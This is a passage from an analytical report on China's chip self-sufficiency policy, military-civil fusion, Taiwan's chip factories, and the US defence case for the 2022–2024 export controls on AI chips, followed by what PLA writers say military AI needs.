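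Beijing responded mostly with money. In October 2019 it set up a second phase of the national fund with 204 billion yuan, about $29 billion (Liu, 2019, *China IC 'Big Fund' Phase II Aims Self-Sufficiency*). The first phase had invested in 23 chip companies. The second helped fund SMIC's factories and Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment, a maker of chipmaking machines (Fortune, 2024). Huawei received subsidies and tax breaks, and it and SMIC built up stocks in case of further restrictions. In August 2020 the State Council issued another set of policies for chips and software, which stressed the industries' role in a new technological and industrial revolution, according to a summary by the standards organisation SESEC (2020). The government therefore still justified its support for the industry partly by growth, even after the Huawei ban.

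Despite the investment, China's industry still could not replace American chips, which frustrated the country's leaders. The authorities later investigated the national fund's former head for corruption. But Huawei became the central company in the state's effort to develop domestic chips, according to *Semiconductors* by MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

Beijing adopted its policy of chip self-sufficiency before the American restrictions that are sometimes said to have caused it. The server campaign, Xi's warnings of 2013 and the national fund all came before the United States listed the supercomputing centres, and years before it banned ZTE. The bans changed the behaviour of Chinese companies more, since most had kept buying the best chips they could get. Huawei had good commercial reasons to keep using TSMC until Washington made that impossible. It then became the large,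 technically demanding customer that Chinese chipmakers had lacked.

### Four defence arguments for a Chinese chip industry

Chinese writing on defence electronics uses more military reasoning than Xi's speeches do, and gives four arguments for a strong domestic industry.

The most familiar defence reason for valuing better chips is that they improve conventional forces. Chips go into precision weapons, radar, drones and the networks that connect commanders to their units. Chinese military planners had reason to worry, because China's state defence institutes in the 1990s made processors several generations behind Western ones.

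The second argument is that a country that understands chip design thoroughly is better able to sabotage an enemy's electronics. For example, it might alter a chip during manufacture so that the chip fails on command in wartime. Some PLA strategists hoped to use such methods to cancel out a more advanced opponent's advantages.

The third argument is protection from the same trick and from being cut off from foreign chips. A 2009 book on military components by the PLA's General Armaments Department, which then oversaw weapons development, argued for reducing this risk.

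Finally, Chinese writers argued that a large commercial chip industry could supply the armed forces with better products than the old defence factories could. Chips are dual-use, meaning the same part can serve civilian and military customers, so money that phone buyers spend on better chips can eventually improve missiles.

American defence planners would recognise these concerns. They had based their strategy against the Soviet Union on better electronics. In 1994 Defence Secretary William Perry told the armed forces to buy more ordinary commercial parts. The Pentagon's Trusted Foundry programme uses vetted manufacturers to protect sensitive chips from tampering. The US government has also long warned that Huawei's equipment could give Beijing a way into other countries' networks. Brookings' *China as a "Cyber Great Power"* (2021) shows that Beijing has called these warnings "lame excuses"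 while raising similar concerns about foreign technology at home.

The greatest difference is that none of the four arguments depends on a general lead in AI. They are about equipping the PLA, sabotaging its enemies' systems, protecting its supplies and drawing on the civilian economy. The omission is weak evidence, though, because many of the texts and interviews behind these arguments date from 2004 to 2009, before the capabilities of modern AI were clear.

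The arguments also conflict when the best chip is foreign. The PLA kept developing domestic replacements for certain sensitive parts, but a 2018 market report estimated that China was spending 30 billion yuan a year on military chips from abroad. Fear of depending on foreign suppliers guided a national investment programme, but it did not stop the PLA from importing chips.

### Military-civil fusion

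The policy of military-civil fusion goes back to 2001, when the government told the defence industry to look for military potential in civilian capabilities. Under rules it set out in 2007, a private company could qualify to produce weapons if it had a quality certificate, a security clearance and a permit for the equipment in question.

Xi gave the policy much more political weight. By 2017 he had set up a commission, which he led, to coordinate it, and the national plans for manufacturing and AI both included it. ISDP describes a more centralised system for chips, in which party, military and government bodies steer a "national team" of mostly civilian firms. The military's role is now to set priorities for an industry that earns most of its money from other customers.

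The policy had produced some results by 2021. Jingjia Micro, a commercial company, designed graphics processors that went into Chinese military radars, drones and satellites. SMIC made them on 65- and 28-nanometre processes, far from the most advanced. SMIC says it has no military customers, but this may mean only that it sold to design companies and not to the PLA itself. Phytium, another designer, supplied processors for a supercomputer that simulated the flight of hypersonic missiles.

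In April 2021 the US government added seven more Chinese supercomputing organisations to the Entity List, including Phytium, Sunway Microelectronics and the Wuxi centre that housed TaihuLight, according to the Federal Register (2021). Grevatt, in *US adds Chinese supercomputing groups to its Entity List*, calls this the Biden administration's first move against China's military modernisation through military-civil fusion. The 2015 listing had stopped American chips from reaching Chinese supercomputers, and the 2021 listing was aimed partly at the organisations that designed the Chinese replacements.

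The listings show that some civilian technology reached the PLA, but not that fusion can deliver it reliably or on a large scale. ISDP is unsure whether the policy can overcome the industry's dependence on foreign tools and know-how. The policy could also make the PLA's own dependence worse. Phytium designed its chips in China, but TSMC manufactured the advanced ones in Taiwan, so a PLA programme that switched from an American processor to Phytium's still relied on a foreign-controlled supply chain. Commercial chips are also generally less resistant to radiation than purpose-built military ones, so they are a poor choice for some weapons and satellites.

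These limits affect how export controls should work. If military-civil fusion were seamless, selling an advanced chip to any Chinese company would effectively mean selling it to the PLA, and only a ban on the whole country would work. Restricting particular buyers can achieve more if fusion is patchy, but only as long as officials can identify those buyers.

### Taiwan's factories

TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, most of them in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. China gets about 60 percent of its chip imports from the island, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. Some analysts argue that this dependence gives Taiwan a "silicon shield", because an invasion would cut China off from chips its economy needs. On this view, Chinese self-sufficiency would make war more likely. Others argue that the factories make Taiwan a more tempting target,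 since an invader might hope to capture them.

The Chinese statement most often cited for the second view is a May 2022 speech by Chen Wenling, chief economist of the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, a government-linked research institute in Beijing. Chen said that China must seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions on China like those against Russia. The speech shows that someone close to the government was willing to raise the idea in public. But Chen is an economist with no military command, and was discussing how to respond to sanctions rather than why China should go to war.

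There are good reasons to doubt that chips would decide whether China uses force against Taiwan. China shelled islands held by Taiwan's government in the 1950s, three decades before TSMC existed. Its Anti-Secession Law of 2005 sets conditions for using force, all of which concern Taiwan's political status. China's leaders might accept the loss of their chip supply if they saw unification as essential. If they thought an invasion would fail, they would not attempt it just to gain a chip factory.

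China would also gain little by seizing the factories, because they need a constant supply of foreign parts, materials, software and technical support, and many of their engineers might flee or refuse to work. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had an interest in discouraging an invasion, and said in 2022 that one would leave the company's plants unable to operate.

China has benefited considerably from Taiwan's chip industry in peacetime. TSMC made chips for Phytium and Huawei until American rules and pressure stopped it, and around 1,500 senior Taiwanese engineers moved to Chinese chip companies between 2014 and 2018. But the PLA would probably not trust a Taiwanese-owned factory, even one on the mainland, to make chips for its most sensitive systems. Industry insiders say it would regard the owner as a foreign adversary, despite Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China.

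## The American defence case for withholding AI chips, 2021 to 2024

Until August 2022, an ordinary Chinese company could buy Nvidia's best AI chips without an American licence. Export rules restricted sales to organisations on the Entity List and sales of some specialised chips to any buyer. But according to CSET, Bresnick's research centre at Georgetown, the rules didn't cover graphics processors, which include Nvidia's AI chips. By the end of October, BIS required a licence to send an advanced AI chip to anyone in China and planned to refuse most applications.

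### From a two-generation lead to the largest possible one

A year and a half earlier, in March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a government advisory body created by Congress, had recommended much milder controls. Its members feared that sweeping restrictions on general-purpose chips would badly hurt American chipmakers. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) proposed mainly targeting chipmaking machines, especially lithography equipment, which only a few allied countries could supply. The goal was to keep the United States two generations ahead of China in designing and making chips.

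The commission was willing to let Chinese companies keep buying AI chips. Sellers would have to certify that nobody would use the most powerful ones for human rights abuses such as mass surveillance, and report their sales to BIS every quarter. The commission asked for no similar promise about military use, because it did not think restrictions on particular uses would stop a determined adversary. In *Chapter 14* of its final report, it said export controls should keep equipment away from foreign armies and also slow rivals' efforts to build their own industries in sensitive technologies with defence applications.

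Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, dropped the two-generation goal in a speech on 16 September 2022. He said the United States had used a "sliding scale" under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For the most advanced processors and memory chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". Yet in 2002 three government departments had told the GAO that keeping a two-generation lead was not policy.

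In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) gave only a brief reason for withholding AI chips: so many other technologies depend on them. He said advances in computing were producing scientific discoveries and economic growth as well as "driving advanced military modernization efforts". He also pointed to Russia, where Western restrictions had forced the army to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. Russia is a weak precedent for China because it was short of ordinary chips, which Chinese factories make in large numbers.

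The government had already told Nvidia on 26 August that the company needed a licence to sell its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China or Russia, because of the risk of military use, according to ThePrint's *China'a research institute uses US computer chips despite restrictions*.

### The four premises of the October 2022 rule

The fullest official statement of the defence case is the preamble to the rule of 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Its argument comes down to four premises:

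1. Advanced compute gives armed forces an advantage.
2. Chips sold to civilian buyers in China reach the PLA.
3. Sellers and officials cannot reliably tell military buyers from civilian ones.
4. Refusing the chips to the whole country will slow the PLA down.

BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and to improve autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It said China was also using it to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic and other advanced missiles. BIS also cited Chinese authorities' use of AI to monitor citizens, a reason unrelated to the PLA.

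BIS said that Americans who help Chinese chip factories often could not know whether a factory's output would go into missiles, because military-civil fusion made it hard to tell military buyers from civilian ones. The same reasoning applies to sales of finished chips.

BIS also wrote that China had a "demonstrated intent and ability" to use these products for military ends. Most of its evidence concerned supercomputers. The rule tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, and the preamble gave the original grounds for listing 16 of them. They were the four listed in 2015 over nuclear weapons research, the seven listed in 2021, and five listed in 2019 that had developed extremely fast computers and had military ties. All of this is evidence of direct military use, but it is much weaker evidence that the PLA wanted large AI models.

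### How the limits worked

The rule covered chips that reached both of two limits. One was for processing speed, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation (the number of binary digits in the numbers it works on). A chip can usually do twice as many operations per second if the numbers are half as long, so multiplying by bit length puts speeds at different bit lengths on one scale. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800, the limit. BIS later named this measure total processing performance, or TPP.

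The other limit, on how fast the chip could exchange data with other chips, was 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. It exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. BIS had set both limits just low enough to cover the A100. The newer H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of about 15,800.

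Nvidia responded with the A800, which kept the A100's arithmetic performance and TPP of 4,992 but had links of only 400 gigabytes a second. The controls covered only chips that reached both limits, so the A800 was legal to sell. The H800 was a similar version of the H100. Biren, a Chinese designer that relied on TSMC to make its chips, cut its links from 640 to 576 gigabytes a second, according to The Register's *China shops around US bans to power its nuclear weapons research program* (2023).

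Slower links between chips matter most in training. Thousands of chips each work on part of the job and must swap results before the next step, so slower links keep them waiting longer. Good engineers can avoid some of that delay by having the chips swap results while they do other calculations. DeepSeek did this when it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The slower links would hardly have mattered to an army running a finished model on a few chips.

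BIS dropped the link limit in October 2023, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence. This brought the A800 and H800 under the rule. The revision also introduced performance density, a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres, so that buyers could not get round the rule by using many small, efficient chips.

Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, about 15 percent of the H100's and just under the 2,400 threshold for a further control on chips of its density. But TPP does not account for memory, and the H20 has 96 gigabytes to the standard H100's 80 and reads from it faster, at 4 terabytes a second against 3.35. A language model has to read its parameters from memory to produce each token, and the arithmetic units are often idle while it does. The H20 was therefore a poor chip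 for training but a good one for inference. The US government restricted it too in April 2025, as *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) records.

### Which military uses need an AI chip

**Missiles and aircraft.** Most of the PLA's weapons do not contain chips like the A100. Zhou Chenming, a researcher at a military think tank in Beijing, said that those in service run mainly on 45- and 28-nanometre chips, according to the South China Morning Post's *New US export limits on AI chips won't affect PLA immediately*. He had an obvious interest in playing down the American controls, but his claim is supported by the engineering constraints. An A100 draws up to 400 watts, which is a lot of power and heat for a missile. A missile's chips also have to survive violent acceleration. A weapon typically needs a handful of modest processors that SMIC can make in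 China. A drone that recognises targets needs a better chip, but still a small, low-power one well below the 2022 limits.

**Radar.** BIS had radar on its list, but much of a modern radar's performance comes from gallium nitride, a material used in chips that amplify radio signals rather than compute. A phased-array radar steers its beam electronically with hundreds or thousands of small transmitters, each with its own amplifier. China dominates the supply of gallium and restricts its export. Zhang, in *China's 'silent sanction' on US semiconductors creates a weapons generation gap*, cites a Chinese Academy of Sciences report that said China was deploying these radars faster and more widely than the United States. The academy published the report on the day of a military parade in September 2025, so some exaggeration is likely. AI could help a radar or jammer recognise unfamiliar signals,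 but on an aircraft this again takes a few low-power processors.

**Nuclear simulation.** The best evidence that American chips helped Chinese weapons research comes from nuclear simulation, although the AI chip limit is a poor match for this work. A simulation of an explosion divides the material into millions of cells and updates each one over many tiny time steps. Rounding errors build up, so researchers generally use 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 decimal digits. AI training works well with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. At 64 bits, the A100 performs at most 19.5 trillion operations a second, which would give it a TPP of only 1,248.

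AI chips have since become worse at this kind of arithmetic. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026), AMD's best chip of 2025 is 63 times as fast as Nvidia's best at 64-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, is about six times as fast as Nvidia's 2025 chip. Programmers can recover some of the loss by combining many low-precision operations into a precise one, but a weapons laboratory choosing hardware for conventional simulation would not necessarily want the newest AI chip.

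The China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs the country's nuclear weapons, has been on the US Entity List since 1997. It still bought American chips at least a dozen times in the two and a half years from 2020, according to the Wall Street Journal investigation *China's Top Nuclear-Weapons Lab Used American Computer Chips Decades After Ban* (Lin and Strumpf, 2023). In a November 2020 tender, CAEP sought systems with 60 Intel processors and 49 Nvidia chips, four of them V100s. Many of its purchases went to a laboratory for computational fluid dynamics, a field that includes modelling nuclear explosions.

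The reporters also found 34 CAEP research papers from the previous decade that mentioned American chips. Nuclear experts thought at least seven could be relevant to maintaining warheads. Six of those concerned inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers set off a small fusion reaction. Countries that no longer test nuclear weapons use such experiments to improve their computer codes for checking stockpiles. One of the papers used a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card for video games.

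These were small numbers of fairly old chips. The V100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,000 and links of 300 gigabytes a second, so the October 2022 limits would not have covered it. CAEP's place on the Entity List should have stopped the sale but had already failed to do so.

Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound, and their designers have to calculate heat, lift and drag for hundreds or thousands of configurations. Iain Boyd, an aerospace engineer, told the Washington Post that this could take a decade without supercomputers (republished by the University of Colorado Boulder, 2021). In 2016, the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center (CARDC), which a PLA major general runs, unveiled a supercomputer for aerodynamic work that used Phytium's general-purpose processors. Former officials and analysts told the newspaper that the machine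 simulated hypersonic flight, though CARDC's papers on it did not mention weapons.

American software may have mattered as much as the chips. In October 2022 the Washington Post traced more than 300 sales of American technology since 2019 to groups in China's hypersonic and missile programmes. The sales included specialised software for simulating the forces on an aircraft in flight. One Chinese scientist told the paper that "we can't do certain things without foreign technology". A ban on AI chips would not have affected these sales.

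The October 2022 rule included a separate restriction better suited to limiting simulation, which covered goods for any Chinese supercomputer capable of 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. Reaching the 64-bit threshold would take around 5,000 A100s. BIS expected the controls on AI chips and related products to generate about 1,600 extra licence applications a year, and those on supercomputers and chip factories only five. In practice, the rule mostly affected ordinary commercial sales of AI chips.

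Intelligence analysis and decision support are a better fit for AI chips, though they can require only a few. A model that finds ships in satellite photographs may take up less than a gigabyte and run on a gaming card. Language models that summarise reports or propose plans are much bigger. One with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so it needs at least two 80-gigabyte A100s, and more if many officers use it at once. A single server with eight chips could support a headquarters. Bresnick lists combining data from many sensors among the tasks that need advanced compute, because the data arrive continuously and the answers have to come quickly.

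In *Don't Be Fooled, Advanced Chips Are Important for National Security* (2025), the semiconductor policy specialist Jimmy Goodrich gives a longer list that includes rapid intelligence analysis, nuclear modelling, hypersonic research and biodefence. All of these use powerful computers, but they do not necessarily depend equally on the chips the rule covers.

The 2022 BIS list left out cyber operations. Password guessing runs well on gaming cards, and ordinary computers are enough for most break-ins. But an attacker using a large model to search software for weaknesses can get more results with more chips by running many copies at once. Cyber operations could therefore require anything from one server to thousands of advanced chips.

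Training large models requires more advanced chips, and faster links between them, than any other military use. Training the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier, which requires 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, would take 10,000 A100s about seven weeks at half their peak speed. The same number of V100s would take just under four months. The PLA can leave this training to a civilian company and adapt the finished model with its own data, which takes far fewer chips.

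The claim that advanced compute gives a military advantage is strongest for large AI models and systems that process a lot of data quickly, and weakest for the missiles and radars already in service. The October 2022 rule makes more sense as an attempt to preserve a general lead in AI than as a way to keep particular components out of Chinese weapons. The rule's most vivid examples, nuclear and hypersonic weapons, are a good reason to control supercomputers and check buyers, but a weaker reason to set the limit at the speed of an A100.

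### Can sellers tell military buyers apart?

The cases from before 2023 strongly support BIS on this point. CAEP got its chips from resellers in China, and anyone could buy some of the same models on Taobao, a shopping website. Nvidia said no company could track where every personal computer ended up. The Register pointed out that the GTX 1080 Ti uses the same basic chip as the Tesla P40, a data-centre product, so controlling only one of them achieves little.

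Written promises were not much use either. Phytium signed an agreement with Alchip, the Taiwanese firm that completed its chip designs, saying that the chips were not for military use. An American distributor licensed aeronautical software to a Beijing company called Hifar, which listed more than 50 military groups and suppliers on its website. The distributor told the Washington Post that he had not checked whether Hifar's customers were military, because "they promised me and I trust them".

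Checking buyers may still work despite these failures. Better enforcement might have stopped both Hifar, which advertised its military customers, and Phytium, which had well-documented ties to the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. In *Addressing Gaps in US Export Controls Related to China* (2022), the non-proliferation researcher Ian Stewart lists American processors among the goods reaching Chinese military computing. He wanted to stop distributors from selling sensitive technology to unknown end users, which could work for specialised software and expensive servers, but hardly for gaming cards.

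Under a countrywide ban, officials no longer have to judge each Chinese buyer, but they still have to notice when a company in a third country passes chips on to China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls rely on someone being able to check who is using a chip after its sale, but provide no way to do so.

The PLA can also acquire a model that a civilian company trained on American chips, as the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* found in PLA purchasing records. No check on the chips' buyer would catch this, because the company can be an honest civilian customer when it buys them. This is probably the best argument for a countrywide rule, though it hardly appears in the October 2022 preamble.

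### How much would denial slow the PLA?

This is the least certain of the four premises. The preamble lists what the PLA could do with advanced chips but doesn't estimate how long the same work would take without them. Analysts told the South China Morning Post in October 2022 that they expected little immediate effect on the Chinese military, which fits with how few of its weapons used such chips. The CAEP purchases show that a laboratory can obtain a few dozen chips even after 25 years on a blacklist. None were from the latest generation, but the laboratory's research may not have needed newer ones.

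Withholding chips should hinder large training projects more than small ones, because large projects are hard to supply through small resellers. Worse chips do not make training impossible, because a developer can use more of them, wait longer or train a smaller model, but all of these take time or money. Bresnick calls export controls a delaying tactic that gives the Pentagon time, which seems about right. A delay in civilian AI matters to the PLA if its officers lack good models, but better chips would not help them much if they lack useful data or have not learned to trust the software.

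BIS spent the next two years closing gaps. After the October 2023 revision, CSET explained that officials were worried about chips for training the frontier models with the "most significant potential for advanced warfare applications", such as unmanned combat systems and automatic target recognition. This explained why training mattered more clearly than the 2022 preamble had. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) reports that in December 2024 BIS added 140 companies to the Entity List and restricted high-bandwidth memory. This memory sits in stacks beside the processor and supplies it with data, so the restriction made it harder for Huawei to build good AI chips in China. Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries. Bresnick reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were still doing so in June 2026, five months before BIS issued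 its rule on remote access.

### Is the real target China's economy?

Critics of the rule say that the military argument is a pretext for holding back China's economy and its AI industry. Beijing made this accusation before the rule existed. When Washington put Phytium on the Entity List in April 2021, foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian accused the United States of protecting a "technological monopoly and hegemony".

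The rule's design gives the critics plenty of evidence. It applies to a Chinese hospital or video company as much as to a missile designer. Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead, a goal with no natural limit, and he spoke of growth and military strength together. In *US Drops New Export Controls* (2022), American trade lawyers at ArentFox Schiff predicted damage to China's chip, advanced computing and supercomputer industries and added that this "was clearly the point of the new rule". *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the goal as slowing Chinese advances in AI, with no mention of the military.

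The limits have also begun to cover some central processors as well as AI chips. According to CSET's *A Growing Yard*, designers are adding AI computing features to central processors, and some of these processors now exceed the threshold. BIS had not said whether it intended to control general-purpose processors for all of China.

Defenders reply that only a countrywide rule could work, because China's own policy was to move civilian technology into the armed forces. They also deny that the rule pushed a willing customer towards self-reliance. According to CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, Chinese leaders had already decided to end their dependence on American technology, and the controls were meant to defeat their strategy of both buying chips and building their own. The record from 2013 to 2020 supports the claim that China's decision came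 before the controls.

Defenders can add that the rule did not restrict most of the chip trade. Chinese companies could still buy phone processors, most laptop chips and less powerful graphics cards, and a government trying to wreck China's economy would probably have blocked those sales too.

The critics are right that the rule was bound to hurt civilian AI, and BIS must have known it, but that does not make the military purpose a pretence. If the danger is that the PLA will adopt whatever models Chinese companies build, the policy is supposed to work by slowing those companies. But this argument holds only if the PLA wants large models and can use them, and BIS's evidence of Chinese intentions in 2022 was mostly about supercomputers for designing weapons.

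## What Chinese military writers say AI needs, 2017 to 2026

Chinese officers, defence engineers and academics have published thousands of articles about AI in war, and they generally want the PLA to use AI more. The obstacles they name are mostly poor data, untrustworthy software and weak communications. They rarely mention chips, either before or after the October 2022 rule.

### From mechanization to intelligentization

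The PLA divides its modernization into three overlapping stages. In the first, mechanization, it acquires modern tanks, ships and aircraft. In the second, informatization, which has been its aim since the early 2000s, it networks them so they can share information. In the third, intelligentization (an awkward translation of the Chinese term), it uses AI to interpret this information, speed up decisions and control some weapons automatically. Intelligentized warfare is the kind of fighting that should result. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People’s Liberation Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a review for the American research institute RAND, explain that the third stage follows from the second because the PLA needs AI to manage the data once enough modern weapons are producing it.

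At the party congress of October 2017, Xi told the PLA to achieve basic mechanization and make progress on informatization by 2020, and to speed up intelligentization. The national plan for 2021 to 2025 told the PLA to develop all three together. But intelligentization still had no official definition. In *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, Bassler and Noon (2021) found no formal plan for it either. In *China’s Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) thinks the vagueness is deliberate.

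Many Chinese writers value AI as a chance to overtake the United States. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who ran the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission, predicted in 2017 that AI would change how armed forces organise, equip themselves and fight, according to The Strategy Bridge's *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare*. That October he called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" for the PLA to pass its competitors. The American lead rests on decades of spending on ships, aircraft and their crews, and some of that investment will matter less if AI changes what wins wars.

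This hope persisted in 2025, when Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, wrote that AI could open a new generational gap between the PLA and the forces of developed countries. Another author warned that the PLA might miss a whole era if it let the chance go, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Declares World-Class Ambitions with ‘Strongest Army’ Benchmark*.

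Liu was describing how armed forces use AI, whereas the similar-sounding American argument is about a general lead in the technology. The PLA could overtake in his sense without the world's most capable model if it put good enough models into service faster.

### Which Chinese texts carry authority

Xi's speeches and the party's formal documents matter most because officials have to act on them. When others repeat a phrase word for word, it is one sign that the phrase has become policy. In March 2024 Xi called for "new quality productive forces" and "new quality combat forces", meaning economic and military capabilities built on new technology, to strengthen each other. Hope, in *New Quality Combat Forces Underpin Military Modernization*, found the same wording in the Central Committee's recommendations for the next five-year plan and in a commentary by Zhang Youxia, then a vice-chair of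 the Central Military Commission. PLA scholars also repeated it in articles.

The party now mostly talks about an "integrated national strategic system and capabilities", which includes much of what it called military-civil fusion. The older term appears in neither the plan for 2021 to 2025 nor the recommendations for its successor, but this does not mean that Beijing has dropped the policy.

Outsiders depend heavily on textbooks to understand Chinese military doctrine, above all *The Science of Military Strategy* from the PLA's National Defense University. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, calls the 2020 edition a decisive turn because it made intelligentized warfare the main model of future conflict. The edition put AI, autonomy, big data and efforts to influence an enemy's thinking at the centre of China's strategic outlook. The book is good evidence of what the university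 wants senior officers to learn, but it does not determine budgets or equipment orders.

PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper, is harder to interpret. Its editors check that articles fit party and military positions, but a signed piece on its Military Forum page is one author's argument. In February 2020 a writer there urged the PLA to build an advantage in computing power. Three months later another writer in the paper warned that military AI could start an arms race, fail under attack and weaken human oversight (PLA Daily, 2020). The editors accepted both pieces, so neither can be taken as the PLA's view. An author's career also matters. Hu Xiaofeng, who co-wrote *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* for the paper in 2025, had been a major general and the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system.

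Researchers and engineers who write for technical journals have less authority, and civilian academics generally have the least. Jia and Wang (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact on War*, argued that AI would make conventional forces faster and harder to destroy without upsetting nuclear deterrence. Jia taught at China Foreign Affairs University and Wang at Peking University. Their article is reasonable strategic analysis, but it is little evidence of what the PLA intends to buy.

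The most authoritative texts tend to be the least specific. An engineer's detailed description of a shortage doesn't commit anyone to fixing it, but it is often more useful for understanding what AI needs.

### The obstacles in 59 journal articles

Bresnick's 2024 study for CSET is the most detailed account of these complaints. He searched China's main database of academic journals for articles from 2020 to 2022 that paired AI or machine learning with terms such as weapons, deterrence and strategic stability. He read all 130 relevant articles and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. People at PLA units, universities and academies wrote 20 of these, engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at other universities wrote 12. Most of the other 11 gave no affiliation. Over three-quarters of the 59 appeared in journals run by the PLA, the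 defence industry or other government bodies.

Because criticising the PLA in print can damage a career, Bresnick treated a recommendation to develop a technology as evidence that its author thought China was weak in it. This is sensible, though engineers also recommend work they want funded.

**Trustworthy AI.** Many writers doubted that current systems were fit for combat. They complained that nobody could explain why a neural network reached a given answer, and that an enemy could fool one with altered images. Several feared that unpredictable systems would start or escalate a war. Others said soldiers would not use a system they did not trust.

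**Data.** China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training AI. Exercises are a poor substitute because they lack the scale and intensity of real fighting. Writers from the Dalian Naval Academy reported that some military records existed only on paper. Others wrote that battle data would be hard to label correctly even if the PLA had it, because the enemy would try to deceive its sensors.

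**Networks and sensors.** Chinese military writers worried that intruders could corrupt training data or take control of AI systems without anyone noticing. They also thought that Chinese sensors, especially underwater ones, were worse than the best foreign ones, and that the PLA had trouble combining readings from different types of sensor.

**Communications.** Drones produce more video than many military data links can carry, and jamming can cut the links altogether. Long-range communication with underwater vehicles is even harder. Some writers recommended 5G networks, and others wanted drones that could operate without a constant connection.

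**Standards and testing.** Different organisations were developing equipment in what one paper called "scattered and chaotic conditions", so their equipment might not work together. Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face, and the PLA lacked agreed ways to test such weapons.

Most of the writers thought the United States was ahead in military AI. Two researchers at a Tsinghua University laboratory wrote that China's military AI was "still in its infancy", which Bresnick considers an exaggeration.

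Bresnick mentions domestic chips in one sentence of the study, where he writes that a few papers called for China to develop its own semiconductor hardware for computers that sift large amounts of data. He cites two, a 2020 article about AI in helicopters and a 2021 review of unmanned anti-aircraft weapons. He also cites the review for the related point that limited computing power was holding back China's ability to combine data from many sensors.

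The clearest statement about foreign supply concerned sensors. In January 2020 Guo Yuansheng, vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry association, reported fears that trade and technology rivalry with the United States would make it "impossible" for Chinese firms to obtain the most advanced technology. He wanted the state to secure supply by funding companies developing semiconductors and other materials for sensors, and his association's members stood to receive the money.

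### Why the authors may have left chips out

One likely explanation is that nearly all the articles appeared before the October 2022 rule, and an author writing in 2021 had little reason to list AI chips as an obstacle. But after the American measures against Huawei, SMIC and Phytium, anyone who followed the subject knew that access to chips was insecure.

Bresnick's search terms may also have missed some of the concern, because they would exclude an article about military processors that did not mention AI and weapons together in its title or abstract. The 59 articles did include some work by chip specialists, however. The Xi'an Microelectronics Technology Institute was among the most common author affiliations, with four appearances.

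Bresnick does not claim that any of these writers influenced the PLA. Officers who knew about secret projects would probably not have discussed them in a journal, and even PLA researchers may not have known what other units had. The articles are better evidence of which complaints specialists considered normal than of the PLA's actual condition.

They are still relevant to the American case. If bad data and jammed links were the main constraints in 2022, better chips would not have removed them. But some of the proposed remedies need a lot of computing power. Some Chinese military writers wanted to make up for missing combat data with simulated battles and artificially generated examples, and an army that does this on a large scale needs more chips than one with good records of real wars. Others preferred methods that learn from a few examples.

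### Computing power as a source of combat power

Some PLA writers treated compute as essential. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), published by the American defence research organisation CNA, reviewed 52 Chinese articles from 2017 to 2020, 69 percent of them from PLA Daily. The writers presented data, algorithms and computing power as the three foundations of intelligent warfare, and 31 of the articles discussed at least one of the three. In June 2019, one PLA Daily writer called such warfare impossible without strong computing power.

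The February 2020 article on the Military Forum page called for the PLA to use AI computing, and supercomputers in particular, to combine satellite images, text, audio and battlefield signals. The system would then identify targets and forecast what might happen next (PLA Daily, 2020). This is a direct military use, and the emphasis on supercomputing fits the concerns that BIS raised in 2022. But this was one signed article, with much less authority than doctrine, and it is not evidence that anyone approved the purchases it implied.

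These articles are consistent with the journal papers that barely mention chips, because a writer can think computing power is vital and also think China has enough of it. Before the controls, Chinese military writers often called computing power important, but few called it scarce.

In a 2025 PLA Daily article on fighting against AI, Kang and Li, two professors at the PLA's Army Engineering University, worried that an enemy might attack computing centres or the power plants that support them. Such an attack only makes sense if computing power contributes to combat power. They were concerned with protecting equipment the PLA already relied on, which is equally vulnerable to missiles whether its chips are imported or Chinese.

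### Writing after the American controls

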